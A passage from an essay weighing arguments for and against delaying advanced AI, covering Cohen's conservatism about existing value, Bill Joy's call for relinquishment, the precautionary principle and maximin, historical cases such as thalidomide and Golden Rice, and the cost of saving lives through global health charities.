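The New Zealand philosopher Nicholas Agar applies a related argument to radical enhancement, which he defines as raising human abilities far beyond what people can achieve today. His book *Humanity's End* (2010) criticises Kurzweil and Bostrom, among others. Agar argues that humans rightly value some experiences and ways of living that might have no value for beings of another kind. If so, people who turned themselves into such beings could give up much that was good in their lives, and their satisfaction afterwards would not prove that they had chosen well. He accepts more moderate enhancement.

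Cohen was reluctant to remove even envy from human nature. He conjectured that our bad traits are part of what makes us the particular creatures we cherish. Pugh and colleagues think his view has an advantage over the usual defences of human nature, which have to explain why blind evolution should have produced something special. Cohen holds that human nature is worth keeping because it is valuable and already exists.

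But Pugh and colleagues think the view rules out much less than it first seems to. Cohen wanted All Souls to keep its identity, though not to stay exactly the same. Installing electricity did not threaten that identity, but turning the chapel into a gym would. Pugh and colleagues call a change "organic" if it respects the value already there, largely by continuing a thing's form and function without breaking our sense of its history. Sudden changes are often harder to make organic, but a slow change can also fail to be organic, since a modern glass tower in the middle of the quad would be just as incongruous if it took thirty years to build.

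Some enhancements would even conserve existing value. For example, a husband whose pathological envy is destroying his marriage might take a drug to save it. Pugh and colleagues are more troubled by a proposal, which they take from the philosopher Robert Sparrow, to make all future children female. Even if the results were better overall, the change would be a radical break with human life as it has been.

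A doctor who uses AI to read scans is rather like a college that installs electricity. A parliament that lets machines write every law and merely passes them is harder to classify, because it would keep its form but its members would no longer do most of what made it valuable. Pugh and colleagues admit that the notion of organic change is still vague, and many of the changes people fear from AI are borderline cases like this one.

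### A language in a richer world

Imagine an island whose 2,000 inhabitants live by fishing and speak a language found nowhere else. Advanced AI makes them so rich that they no longer need to fish, and their children grow up talking in English to friends and tutors around the world. Forty years later, nobody speaks the island language at home. Everyone is healthier and has more to read, and nobody forced them to give anything up.

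If only the amount of value matters, the islanders' switch to English is no cause for regret as long as English gives them at least as much value as their own language did. Cohen could say that something with particular value has been lost. The older islanders have also lost something with personal value, because their parents spoke the language to them. Recordings would preserve evidence of the language, but nobody would be arguing or telling jokes in it. The language could have changed a great deal without being lost. Borrowing English words for new machines, for example, would have been an organic change.

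This doesn't mean that anyone should have kept AI off the island. Keeping people poor so that they go on speaking a language would be unjust, and Cohen puts justice first. Wealth could also help the language survive, by paying for schools and for translation software that let the islanders deal with the outside world in their own language. A way of life that depended on necessity is harder to preserve. Fishing for a living requires the old words for winds and ropes, which islanders might not bother to use if they fished only at weekends.

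Cohen thought the Conservative Party overlooked losses of this kind. The blog post *The Fundamental Tension in Modern Conservativism* quotes his complaint that Conservatives praise small-town life and then hand it over to Wal-Mart. The post argues that markets create wealth partly by destroying existing jobs and communities so that land and labour can be used more efficiently. If AI makes the world richer in this way, some of the gains will come from destroying jobs and communities that people value.

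### People are worth keeping too

Every person alive is an existing thing of value, with a far stronger claim to preservation than a college. Pugh and colleagues therefore think Cohen's view supports drugs that would stop ageing, because extending a life conserves it, much as replacing worn stonework conserves a building. They also think the view gives existing people priority over possible future ones, which brings it close to the person-affecting view that Bostrom adopts in his argument for speed. A conservative about value should mind if each generation died and an equally happy one replaced it, even though someone who cares only about total happiness might not. If superintelligence would save many people now alive, the conservative has a reason to want it soon.

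The conservative also has a reason to fear launching a superintelligence. Suppose that disease will kill 1% of the population if we wait, and that launching now would prevent those deaths but carry a 1% risk of killing everyone. The expected number of deaths is the same either way, and any extra weight she gives to existing people applies equally to both. But the survivors of disease would still have their languages and institutions, which would be lost if everyone died. Even a successful launch might end some of them. On these figures, she should wait. If waiting led to many more expected deaths than launching, though, it would be hard to justify for the sake of languages and institutions.

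Cohen's view is less helpful if the new world is coming whatever we do. Cohen meant "existing" things to include those that will exist in the future regardless of our choice. Bader (2013), in a review of *Finding Oneself in the Other*, points out that the conservative bias then favours the inevitable replacement as much as the thing it will replace. Bader finds it unclear whether we should delay the change out of respect for the present thing, or be indifferent to its timing out of respect for its successor. So if superintelligence is inevitable and only its date is open, Cohen's principle gives no clear guidance on whether to hurry.

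### How much better is better enough?

Cohen declined to say how large an improvement would justify a loss. Harry (2007), in *The Truth in Conservatism*, quotes him asking readers not to expect an account of how far we should honour the conservative truth when it conflicts with others. Bader puts the missing quantity into a formula. Let *x* be the value of an existing thing, *y* the value of its replacement, and Δ(*x*) the extra weight that *x* gets because it exists. We should replace it only if

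*y* − *x* > Δ(*x*)

Suppose a college is worth 100 and gets an extra weight of 20 because it already exists. A new college worth 115 would not justify replacing it, but one worth 125 would. Nobody has shown how to find the right extra weight, or whether it should grow with the value of the thing. If every valuable thing got the same extra weight, we might have to save many minor things before a few great ones.

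Bader also shows that the formula can lead to odd results. Suppose the trustees wrongly choose the replacement worth 115. Once it exists, it gains an extra weight of 20, for a total of 135, so they should refuse to exchange it for the one worth 125 that they should have chosen. People who had opposed an economy run by machines might likewise find, once it existed, that they had a reason to protect it. Bader also asks why the bias should apply only to good things. If existing bad things got extra weight against them, it could be right to replace one with something slightly worse, and to keep doing so until everyone was miserable.

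The formula also gives the least protection against the most ambitious plans. Three successive proposals to improve the college by 15 points would all fail, because each falls short of the required 20, but a single proposal to improve it by 45 would pass. If superintelligence did even a fraction of what Kurzweil expects, the gain would exceed almost any plausible extra weight given to a college or a language.

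Doubts about the gain restore some of that protection. Suppose the college is worth 100, and a replacement would be worth 200 if it worked and nothing if it failed. Someone who considered only the amount of value should accept the replacement if its chance of success is above 50%. If the existing college counts for an extra 20, the chance has to be above 60%. Cohen's argument raises the chance of success that a replacement needs, while Burke's gives us less confidence in any estimate of its actual chance.

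Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, argues that people become attached to the things that make up their lives, and that severing those attachments is painful. This is a reason to favour something people are attached to over something nobody knows yet. It might also make the extra weight easier to estimate, because we could at least ask how many people are attached to a thing and how much they would suffer without it. On this account, the pace of change matters. If a language fades over a century, many of its speakers can go on using it for the rest of their lives, whereas a change that takes five years would cut them off from it. But attachment alone would give us no reason to protect a magnificent cave painting that nobody had found.

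A conservative can answer the demand for a number by saying that nobody has an exchange rate between friendship and money either, yet people still recognise bad trades. She can also say that giving up something good by mistake is harder to correct than keeping something worse than the alternative. New Rambler Review's *Liberal Conservatism* quotes the philosopher Roger Scruton's remark that "good things are easily destroyed, but not easily created". If the islanders keep their language, they can switch to English later, but if they let it die and regret it, they will find it very hard to revive, although Hebrew shows that it can be done.

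Her best answer uses a premise of the argument for speed, that superintelligence would make the world very rich. If it made the world as rich as its advocates expect, we would seldom have to destroy David to make Eve. Supporting schools in the island language would cost almost nothing, as would letting towns keep running their own affairs if they wanted to. So even if the promised wealth is a good reason to build the technology, it is a poor excuse for failing to protect what already exists. This answer works less well for things that wealth itself undermines, such as a life built around the need to fish. To protect those, she may have to ask for more time, and people could die during the delay if the technology would have cured their diseases.

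Cohen's idea of justice makes it harder for a conservative to argue for delay. He was a luck egalitarian, who thought nobody should be worse off than others through bad luck. Pugh and colleagues point out that this could require extensive genetic enhancement of people born with fewer talents, if justice always comes first. McPherson argues in *Existential Conservatism* that Cohen's egalitarianism conflicts with his conservatism, and that he should instead hold that justice requires everyone to have enough. A conservative who agreed could welcome AI that cured disease and ended poverty, and still oppose further upheaval whose only purpose was to make comfortable people richer.

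## Precaution: Bill Joy's call to give up dangerous research

Conservatives about value want more time so that good things can survive a change, while other critics want it because the change could kill us. Joy (2000) made the best-known case of the second kind in *Why the future doesn't need us*. He was hard to dismiss as an enemy of technology, since he had co-founded the computer company Sun Microsystems, was its chief scientist, and had written much of an influential version of the Unix operating system.

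### Joy's argument

In 1998 Joy ran into Kurzweil in a hotel bar and heard him predict that people would become robots or fuse with them. Joy had always thought of intelligent robots as science fiction. But he now expected that by 2030 computers would be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, which he thought would be enough to make such robots possible. He began to worry that his own work might help build the species that replaced ours.

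His argument covers robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology, which would build machines and materials atom by atom. It goes roughly like this:

1. The products of these technologies can copy themselves. A bomb explodes once, but one engineered virus or microscopic robot could become billions.
2. Nuclear weapons require rare materials, secret information and large facilities. The new technologies will require only knowledge, so a small group or even one person could cause a catastrophe, whether deliberately or by accident.
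3. Companies are racing to develop them for profit, and nobody is in charge.
4. We can't build adequate defences, and fleeing into space would leave most people behind.
5. The only realistic alternative is what Joy calls relinquishment, which means giving up the most dangerous technologies and no longer pursuing certain kinds of knowledge.

The fourth step is the weakest. The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed a nanotechnological "immune system" to protect the natural world from runaway replicators, and Joy objects that this system might itself attack the natural world. He says that defences against the other two technologies would also be at least as dangerous as the threats, but gives little evidence. Vaccines are a counterexample, since they defend against engineered viruses without posing a comparable danger.

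Joy also had a worry that doesn't depend on self-replication. Without ever choosing to hand over control, people might let machines make more and more decisions because the machines decide better, until society was so complicated that switching them off would amount to suicide. This worry comes from a passage quoted in one of Kurzweil's books, which Joy read before learning that it was written by Theodore Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber.

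Joy's main precedent for relinquishment is the United States' unilateral decision to abandon biological weapons. American officials had realised that such weapons were hard to invent but easy to copy, so developing them would only create new threats to their own country. International treaties banned biological weapons in 1972 and chemical weapons in 1993. Joy contrasts this with the atomic bomb. Physicists began work on it because they feared that Hitler would get one first, but they carried on after Germany surrendered. A 1946 plan for international control failed, and by 1955 both superpowers had tested hydrogen bombs that aircraft could carry.

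The 1972 treaty banning biological weapons is a less encouraging precedent than Joy suggests. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The treaty had no system of inspections, and Joy accepts that his own proposal would need inspections on an unprecedented scale, with some loss of privacy and commercial secrecy. He also wants scientists to adopt a code of conduct like the Hippocratic oath and to report colleagues who break it.

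Today's most capable AI only partly fits the second step of his argument. Training it takes data centres that cost billions of dollars, which inspectors could find much more easily than a small biology laboratory. But once a company has trained a system, anyone who gets hold of the files can copy them. A ban on training would therefore be easier to enforce than Joy feared, but a ban on using leaked systems would be about as hard to enforce as he feared.

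### Kurzweil's narrower ban

Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, agreed with much of this. He had often defended Joy against people who thought such technologies impossible, and he too wanted to give up some research, though less than Joy did. Kurzweil thought abandoning all of nanotechnology would be wrong, and also impossible, because thousands of projects were making things smaller for thousands of different reasons. He argued that a broad ban would drive the work underground and leave terrorists with a monopoly on the expertise.

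He preferred what he called "fine-grained" relinquishment. For example, engineers could agree never to build machines that can replicate in the natural environment. They could also design replicators that had to get their instructions from a secure central computer, which could refuse to send them. Governments would add regulation and surveillance, and researchers would work on defences. In The Kurzweil Library's *Statement for Extropy Institute Vital Progress Summit*, he described a race in which society had to keep its defences at least one step ahead of misuse.

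Kurzweil's evidence that defence can win comes from computer viruses, which are also artificial and copy themselves. People once feared that viruses would destroy computer networks, but he estimated that the damage they did was worth much less than 0.1% of the benefits of computers and the internet. He conceded that computer viruses don't usually kill anyone, but said that this strengthened his case, since society would work much harder to stop something lethal.

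People would probably work harder to stop a virus that infects humans than one that infects computers, but they might not get a second try. Programmers learned to stop computer viruses by watching thousands of them succeed, and people recovered from the nuisance each time. A virus that infects people also spreads while researchers are still working on the defence. Regulators first authorised a fully tested Covid-19 vaccine almost eleven months after the virus's genome was published. That was extraordinarily fast, but well over a million people had already died.

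Max More, who led the Extropy Institute, a group that hoped to use technology to overcome human limits, was less conciliatory. In *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*, he argued that governments had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which are relatively easy to detect, so they could hardly expect six billion people to give up the new technologies voluntarily when many of them badly needed the benefits. He called the idea a "utopian fantasy" and said that enforcing it would turn it into a "frightening dystopia". But nuclear controls have partly worked. Nine countries have the bomb, many fewer than experts feared in the early 1960s, and controls that only slow the spread of a technology can still be useful.

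The computer scientist Michael Dertouzos doubted that anyone could choose what to give up. The Foresight Institute's *MIT's Dertouzos replies to Bill Joy* reports his argument that we can't say even now whether cars have been good for society on balance, so we have no hope of judging a technology in advance. This is a good objection to banning whole technologies, but it is less persuasive against narrow bans, because we can see that putting lead in petrol was a mistake without deciding whether cars were good overall. His argument also applies to confident promises about what a new technology will do for us.

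### The precautionary principle and its opposite

Joy didn't appeal to any formal rule, but his critics often associate arguments like his with the precautionary principle, a family of rules for restricting an activity before anyone has proved that it does harm. The idea comes from German environmental policy in the 1970s, and versions of it appear in at least fourteen international documents. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, arranges the versions from weak to strong.

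The Rio Declaration, which governments agreed at a United Nations conference in 1992, states the weak form of the precautionary principle. It says that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is not a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Sunstein thinks that no reasonable person could object to this. It is still worth stating because companies often demand proof of harm before they accept regulation, and proof can take decades. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives the example of asbestos, which went on causing lung disease while people waited for the evidence.

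The strong form of the precautionary principle requires governments to restrict an activity if there is any scientifically plausible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the restriction is expensive. The Wingspread Declaration, written by a group of scientists, officials and activists who met in Wisconsin in 1998, partly adopts this form. It leaves out the Rio Declaration's conditions that the damage be serious and the measures cost-effective, and places the burden of proof on whoever wants to carry out the activity.

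In *The Proactionary Principle*, Max More argues that freedom to innovate is so valuable that anyone who wants to restrict a technology should bear the burden of proof, and should count the benefits that people would lose. He wrote it after a 2004 online meeting where Kurzweil and other enthusiasts discussed how to answer the precautionary principle. He complains that users of that principle imagine the worst about new technology while assuming that doing without it is harmless. If earlier generations had applied it widely, he says, we would have no electricity, X-rays or chlorinated water.

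The burden of proof matters most when evidence is scarce. Suppose a company wants to release a new AI system, and nobody can show whether it is safe or dangerous. The Wingspread rule would make the company wait, while More's rule would let it go ahead. To choose between the rules, we need to know whether it would be worse to delay a safe system or to release a dangerous one, and whether we could correct the mistake afterwards.

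More's rule is badly suited to a small chance of an enormous disaster. The revised version, *The Proactionary Principle* (2005), tells decision-makers to consider restrictions only if a harm has "both significant probability and severity", and to deal with proven threats before hypothetical ones. A 0.1% chance of killing all eight billion people amounts to eight million expected deaths, but someone could easily dismiss 0.1% as insignificant. The document also recommends measures with the highest expected benefit and gives extra weight to irreversible harms. If those instructions took priority, More's principle could justify considerable caution about AI.

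### Sunstein's objection

Sunstein argues that the strong precautionary principle gives no guidance at all, which differs from the common complaint that it is too cautious. Nearly every choice, including doing nothing, creates some risk to health or the environment, so a rule that forbids such risks forbids nearly everything.

He gives the example of arsenic in American drinking water. Around 2000 the government proposed to cut the legal limit from 50 parts per billion to 10. Keeping the old limit might have caused more than a hundred deaths a year, so precaution seems to require the new one. But the new limit would cost over $200 million a year and might save as few as five lives. The head of the Environmental Protection Agency also feared that the expense would force some small water companies to close and drive their customers to private wells with even more arsenic. So the principle forbids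 the new limit as well.

Long drug trials protect patients from dangerous medicines, but other patients die waiting for good ones. A ban on nuclear power removes the risk of a nuclear accident, but it may lead to burning more coal, which is also harmful.

Sunstein thinks the precautionary principle seems useful only because people look at some risks and overlook others. Loss aversion makes the harms of a new technology more noticeable than the benefits we forgo without it. Many people also assume that nature is benign, worry most about dangers that come easily to mind, and forget that regulation can have side effects. These tendencies explain why two cautious societies may worry about different things. For example, Europe was stricter than the United States about hormones in beef, while the United States was stricter about mad cow disease.

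In the case of superintelligence, the strong principle forbids a launch because it might kill everyone, but it also forbids delay because people would go on dying of diseases that the machine might have cured. A defender could reply that the principle should apply only to catastrophes, so that the possible extinction of humanity would trigger it but ordinary deaths, however many, would not. This version gives a clear answer as long as only one option risks catastrophe. But if Bostrom is right that a superintelligence could reduce other existential risks, delay also risks catastrophe, and the principle again forbids both options.

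### Choosing the least bad worst case

One way to make the principle more precise is the maximin rule. We find the worst possible outcome of each option, then choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Unlike calculating expected value, this doesn't require probabilities.

The two methods can give different answers. In this invented example, a government can allow or ban a new technology that has a 2% chance of proving disastrous.

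| | Technology is safe (98%) | Technology is disastrous (2%) | Expected value | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow it | 100 | −1,000 | 78 | −1,000 |
| Ban it | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Allowing the technology has a much higher expected value (0.98 × 100 − 0.02 × 1,000 = 78) than banning it, but a government following maximin would ban it, even if the chance of disaster were one in a billion. Maximin is therefore a poor rule for everyday life, because anyone who followed it would never cross a road to buy a newspaper.

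The philosopher Stephen Gardiner therefore proposed in 2006 that we use maximin only in special circumstances, which he adapted from the work of John Rawls. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets them out, there are four conditions:

1. We have no reliable information about the probabilities.
2. We care relatively little about what we could gain beyond the minimum that maximin guarantees.
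3. The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable possible outcomes.
4. The outcomes we are considering are realistic.

Gardiner illustrates the idea with a choice between two gambles. In one we either receive $100 or get shot, and in the other we either receive $50 or get a slap on the wrist. If we don't know the odds, it seems foolish to risk getting shot for an extra $50.

AI clearly meets the third condition, and perhaps the first. People convinced by Thorstad will say that it fails the fourth, at least if the feared disaster depends on an intelligence explosion. But the second condition is the biggest problem, because the possible gains include cures for most diseases. *‘We simply do not know’*, an essay on regulation under uncertainty, points out that if we eliminated the worst-case scenarios for AI, we would also lose extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. It adds that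 Gardiner's rule risks being trivial, since we hardly need a principle to justify avoiding a possible catastrophe when we would give up almost nothing to do so.

Jonathan Aldred reads the second condition in a way that avoids triviality. On his view, some outcomes are so bad that no gain could make up for them, so we can value the gains highly and still refuse the gamble. Extinction is a good candidate for such an outcome. But people accept a small risk of their own death whenever they drive to see a friend. If all eight billion of us willingly ran that risk separately, it isn't obvious that no benefit could justify running it together. The impersonal view does give a reason to treat the two cases differently, since only extinction would prevent all future generations from existing.

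We often know something about the odds even when we can't give an exact figure. In the table, allowing the technology has the higher expected value if the chance of disaster is below about 8.2%. If experts agree that the chance is between 1% and 5%, the government can allow the technology without settling on a number. If they agree that it is between 10% and 50%, the government can ban it. *‘We simply do not know’* recommends this method, known as break-even analysis, when the range is narrow enough. Estimates of the chance that AI will kill everyone run from well below 1% to above 50%, so for now the method won't settle the dispute over AI.

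The cautious option isn't always clear, either. In an example from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, a lake seems to be dying, and adding a chemical might save it but would harm animals that drink the water. He scores the death of the lake at −12 and the harm to the animals at −5. If we add the chemical and the lake dies anyway, the total is −17, whereas the worst result of doing nothing is −12, so under maximin we should do nothing. But we could instead try to minimise regret, the gap between what we got and the best we could have got. Adding the chemical needlessly would leave us 5 points worse off than we could have been, and failing to add it when it would have worked would leave us 7 points worse off, so under this rule we should add it. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) objects more broadly to Gardiner's search for a central principle, arguing that the many different precautions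 navigators take match our intuitions better than his single rule does.

### The value of waiting

A better argument for delay comes from the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher. In 1974 they showed that if a decision can't be undone and we expect to learn more later, it is worth giving up something to keep our options open. This argument requires neither maximin nor any special fear of disaster.

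Suppose a new technology has an 80% chance of bringing benefits worth 100 and a 20% chance of doing permanent harm worth −300. Each year of delay is worth −10.

| Choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Release it now | 20 |
| Test for a year, and detect the harm if it exists | 70 |
| Test for a year, with a 50% chance of detecting the harm if it exists | 40 |
| Wait a year and learn nothing | 10 |
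| Release it now, if we could withdraw it after losing only 10 | 78 |

Testing is worthwhile even if it is unreliable. In this example, a test that detects a harmful technology just one time in six would be no better or worse than not testing. But waiting is a waste if we learn nothing from it, and if mistakes are easy to correct, it is better to release the technology and see what happens. This is More's argument for "learning by acting", and it applies well to most software.

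Anyone who wants to delay AI should be able to say what people will learn in the meantime. We may learn some things about an AI system only once a system of that kind exists, which would make a delay more useful just before a dangerous step than many years earlier. Delay can also do irreversible harm, since we can't bring back a patient who dies waiting for a cure. The best length of delay depends on how fast the danger falls and how many people die in the meantime, as in Bostrom's calculation.

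### Thalidomide and recombinant DNA

The most famous success of precaution is the American refusal to approve thalidomide. A West German company began selling it as a sedative in 1957, and many women took it for morning sickness. In September 1960 an American firm applied to sell it in the United States. Frances Kelsey, a new medical officer at the Food and Drug Administration, thought the safety data were inadequate and kept asking for more. She had read reports of nerve damage in adults and wondered what the drug might do to a fetus. The German company withdrew the drug in November 1961, after doctors had linked it to severe birth defects.

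The drug harmed perhaps 10,000 babies worldwide. About 5,000 of them were in West Germany, where it was sold for four years, which works out to about 1,250 a year. The official count for the United States, where the firm had given samples to doctors, is 17, though some survivors think it is too low. The United States had roughly four times as many births as West Germany, so if Americans had taken the drug at the same rate, a single year of sales would have harmed about 5,000 children. To avoid this, Americans went without one sedative when many others were available.

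The law that followed in 1962, which required companies to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe, is more controversial. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman compared the number of new drugs with the number earlier trends predicted. He concluded that the law had cut the number by more than half without making the average drug noticeably better, and that patients had lost more than they gained. His critics reply that the decline began before 1962, and that drug research also became less productive in Britain, though to a lesser extent. Kelsey's caution about one suspicious drug was clearly worthwhile, but that doesn't show that similar caution about every drug was.

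The moratorium on recombinant DNA is closer to what Joy had in mind. In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and grow it in bacteria. Some feared that a bacterium carrying genes from a cancer virus might escape and spread between people. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten colleagues, including the inventors of the main technique, asked scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. Researchers seem to have complied. In February 1975 about 150 people met at Asilomar in California and replaced the moratorium with safety rules, stricter for riskier experiments.

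The full moratorium lasted only about seven months, though some experiments had to wait longer for suitable laboratories or official guidelines. To test their fears, researchers put the DNA of a mouse virus into bacteria, gave the bacteria to mice, and found that the bacteria were far less infectious than the virus itself. The American government began relaxing its rules in 1979. Berg wrote in 2008 that, as far as anyone knew, none of the countless experiments since then had endangered public health.

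Nobody seems to have measured how much harm the moratorium did, but it was probably small. Bacteria first produced human insulin in 1978, and until it reached the market in 1982 diabetics could use insulin from pigs and cows. James Watson, who signed the 1974 letter, later thought the alarm had been a mistake. Other critics complain that the scientists at Asilomar kept control of regulation for themselves and left biological weapons off the agenda. Watson was right that the danger was small, but he knew this partly because people had checked.

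### Nuclear power and Golden Rice

After the Fukushima accident in Japan in 2011, Germany immediately shut down eight of its seventeen nuclear reactors. It closed the last three in 2023. In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha used hourly data from power stations to estimate how each station would have run if the reactors had stayed open. They found that coal and imported electricity had replaced most of the lost nuclear power. Their 2019 working paper put the cost at about $12 billion a year, mostly from about 1,100 extra deaths a year from air pollution. The 2022 published version gives a range of €3 billion to €8 billion a year.

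If a major accident would cost €500 billion, Germany's reactor closures break even only if they remove an annual accident risk of between 0.6% and 1.6%. The world has had two accidents on the scale of Fukushima or Chernobyl in roughly 20,000 reactor-years of operation, which suggests a risk of about 0.1% a year for ten reactors. The closures therefore seem to have done more harm than good, unless an accident would cost at least six times the assumed €500 billion or German reactors were much more dangerous than average.

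The estimate still depends on things that nobody can observe. The two versions of the study differ widely, which shows how much the assumptions matter, including the value placed on a life. Defenders of the phase-out argue that it encouraged Germany to build wind and solar power faster. If so, a Germany that had kept its reactors might have burned more coal than Jarvis and colleagues assume. But Germany could have built the wind farms anyway and closed its coal plants before its reactors.

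Golden Rice is genetically modified to contain beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency blinds and kills many children in poor countries. Joy himself called the rice "probably a good thing" if its developers took proper care, but strict regulation and hostile campaigns helped keep it off the market for two decades.

Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman (2014), in *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition*, treat the delay as an example of the value of waiting. They calculate that the feared costs of Golden Rice would have to be at least $199 million a year to make it rational for India to keep postponing an irreversible decision. They also estimate that India lost about 1.4 million years of healthy life over a decade because of the delay. The feared harm would therefore have to be about $1,400 for each year of healthy life lost, although nobody had shown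 that the rice would do any harm.

The anthropologist Glenn Stone and the development researcher Dominic Glover dispute the assumption that Golden Rice was ready in 2000. The first version contained little beta-carotene, a much better one appeared only in 2005, and breeders then struggled to produce varieties that yielded as much as the rice that farmers already grew. Ordinary technical problems therefore caused some of the delay, though it is hard to say how much. The Philippines approved commercial planting in 2021, but a court there revoked the permit in 2024, citing a lack of scientific certainty about safety.

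Gardiner offered genetically modified crops as a good case for applying maximin, and the philosopher Jon Elster had said the same of nuclear power. *'We simply do not know'* remarks that both examples now look badly out of date. Gardiner and Elster could say that their rule was sound and that they had misjudged the facts, but if two careful philosophers misapplied it, a frightened government easily could too.

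### When caution was cheap

| Case | What people used instead | How long it lasted | Estimated cost of caution | Harm avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thalidomide in the United States | Other sedatives | About a year, until the danger was clear | Very small | Perhaps 5,000 disabled children |
| Recombinant DNA | Other experiments | Seven months, then safety rules | Probably small | Apparently none |
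| German nuclear power | Mostly coal and imports | Permanent | €3–8 billion a year | A small risk of a major accident |
| Golden Rice | Supplements and other foods, which missed many children | Two decades or more | 1.4 million life-years in India, disputed | None known |

Caution did little harm when people had a good substitute. Americans who couldn't get thalidomide could take another pill, whereas Germans who lost nuclear power breathed more coal smoke. Restrictions also worked better when they addressed a question that research could answer and had a planned end. The biologists who began a moratorium in 1974 arranged a meeting to decide what should replace it, but opponents of Golden Rice have never agreed on what evidence would satisfy them.

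Holbrook and Briggle (2013), in *Knowing and acting*, observe that how much knowledge people demand before acting is likely to depend on whether they stand to receive the benefits or suffer the side effects. The biologists' moratorium held up their own research, which gave them a reason to keep it short. Many campaigners against Golden Rice lived in rich countries where hardly anyone lacks vitamin A, so they had little to gain from it. AI companies have an incentive to go fast, because they would receive much of the profit while everyone would share the danger.

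A delay to advanced AI would have some features of each kind. It could be short and have a specific purpose, like the moratorium on recombinant DNA, and people could keep using the AI they already have. But existing AI is no substitute for a cure for cancer. If superintelligence would soon produce one, a long delay could do as much harm as the campaign against Golden Rice did, according to that campaign's critics.

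None of the four cases involved a serious risk of human extinction. Recombinant DNA comes closest, because an escaped organism could have multiplied and nobody could have recalled it, but even there most people feared an epidemic rather than extinction. We can't learn how often extinction warnings are right by counting the past ones that proved false, because nobody would be here to count one that had proved true.

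Joy recounts that before the first atomic test, in 1945, physicists worried that the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. They calculated a three-in-a-million chance of destroying the world, and went ahead. About 2.3 billion people were alive then, so the expected death toll was roughly 7,000, not counting future generations. Edward Teller, who had first raised the possibility, said he was later able to rule it out entirely. The physicists could use well-understood laws to check the danger beforehand, but AI researchers can't yet do the same because they have no comparable theory of how a superintelligence would behave.

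## Poverty first: the claim of present problems

People can put poverty first without fearing AI or doubting that superintelligence would be wonderful. When a Reddit user asked Bill Gates in 2015 about research into living much longer, Gates replied that it seemed "pretty egocentric while we still have malaria and TB" for rich people to fund such research, though he admitted that a longer life would be nice.

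Someone who says this kind of thing may have any of four objections in mind.

- Money and talent should go to remedies that already work. Gates was making this objection. Thorstad has a version about charity, in which the singularity thesis helped to shift donations from global health towards preventing an AI catastrophe.
- Talk of the far future distracts people from present harm. Thorstad quotes a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, which complained of a tendency "to dwell on radical long-term outcomes of AI research". In 2023 an editorial in *Nature* told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday".
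- The gains will go to the rich. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argue that the race to build human-level AI harms marginalised groups and concentrates power, while its supporters claim to be helping humanity. They would rather see systems built for particular tasks, which people can test.
- Certain needs outrank speculative ones. An essay in The Conversation calls superhuman AI even more speculative than human-level AI, and says that ordinary AI could already help with climate change, pandemics and inequality.

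Critics raise these objections against both people who want to speed up AI development and people who want to spend money making AI safe. An objection can succeed against one group and fail against the other.

### What it costs to save a life

The best-known figures come from GiveWell, an American organisation that looks for the charities that do the most good per dollar. Its *Our Top Charities* lists four programmes and estimates what they achieved with the money GiveWell directed to them between 2022 and 2024.

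| Programme | Cost of reaching one person | Cost of saving one life |
|---|---|---|
| Vitamin A supplements | $2 a year | $3,500 |
| Medicine to prevent malaria | $7 | $4,000 |
| Cash for parents who get their babies vaccinated | $146 | $4,500 |
| Bed nets | $6 a net | $5,500 |

Saving a life costs so much more than buying a net because most people who sleep under a net would have survived without it. GiveWell (2021) gives an example from Guinea, where $4,500 bought about 1,000 nets. People used about 795 of them, and each net covered 1.8 people on average, so the nets protected 1,431 people. About 12 of those people would otherwise have died each year from all causes, and the nets reduced this to about 11.4. Since the nets lasted for 2.1 years, they prevented about 1.3 deaths. GiveWell counted this as one life because it expected other funders to respond by moving some of their own money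 elsewhere.

GiveWell's staff have found faults in these estimates. *What We Learned From Red Teaming Our Top Charities* reports that they took noisy disease data too much at face value. They may also have overestimated the cost-effectiveness of vitamin A by about 20%, because they overlooked how it interacts with another programme. Correcting for this would raise the estimated cost of saving a life from $3,500 to $4,200. That difference matters to a donor choosing between charities, but it is tiny compared with the disagreements about superintelligence.

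Every day 170,000 people die. Saving that many at $5,000 each would cost $850 million, but the price would not hold at that scale. GiveWell (2026) has directed just over $1 billion to malaria prevention in nineteen years and expects that money to save more than 235,000 lives. Most people who die on a given day have heart disease, cancer or another illness of old age, which no charity can prevent for $5,000.

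Giving What We Can's *Finishing the fight* shows how much more money malaria charities could use at roughly today's cost per life saved. The charity that distributes the nets is about $200 million short for 2026, and the one that supplies the malaria medicine could use another $100 million to $200 million a year. At the costs in the table, filling both gaps would save between 61,000 and 86,000 people, which is at most about half the number who die in one day.

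Many more children could be saved at a somewhat higher price. More than four million young children die in low- and middle-income countries every year. GiveWell (2026) calculates that seven in eight of these deaths would not happen if those countries had the child death rate of rich ones. Preventing those deaths at $5,000 each would cost about $19 billion a year. Many of these children need hospitals, midwives or clean water, which cost more than nets, but even at five times the price the total would be $95 billion a year.

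About 800 million people, a tenth of the world's population, live below the World Bank's extreme poverty line of $3 a day. Joshua Blumenstock, Paul Niehaus and colleagues estimate in *What Would It Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* (2025) that cash payments could nearly eliminate extreme poverty for about 0.3% of the world's income, or roughly $350 billion a year. In 2025 Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft together spent more than $400 billion on buildings and equipment, much of it for AI.

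### Would the AI money save more lives?

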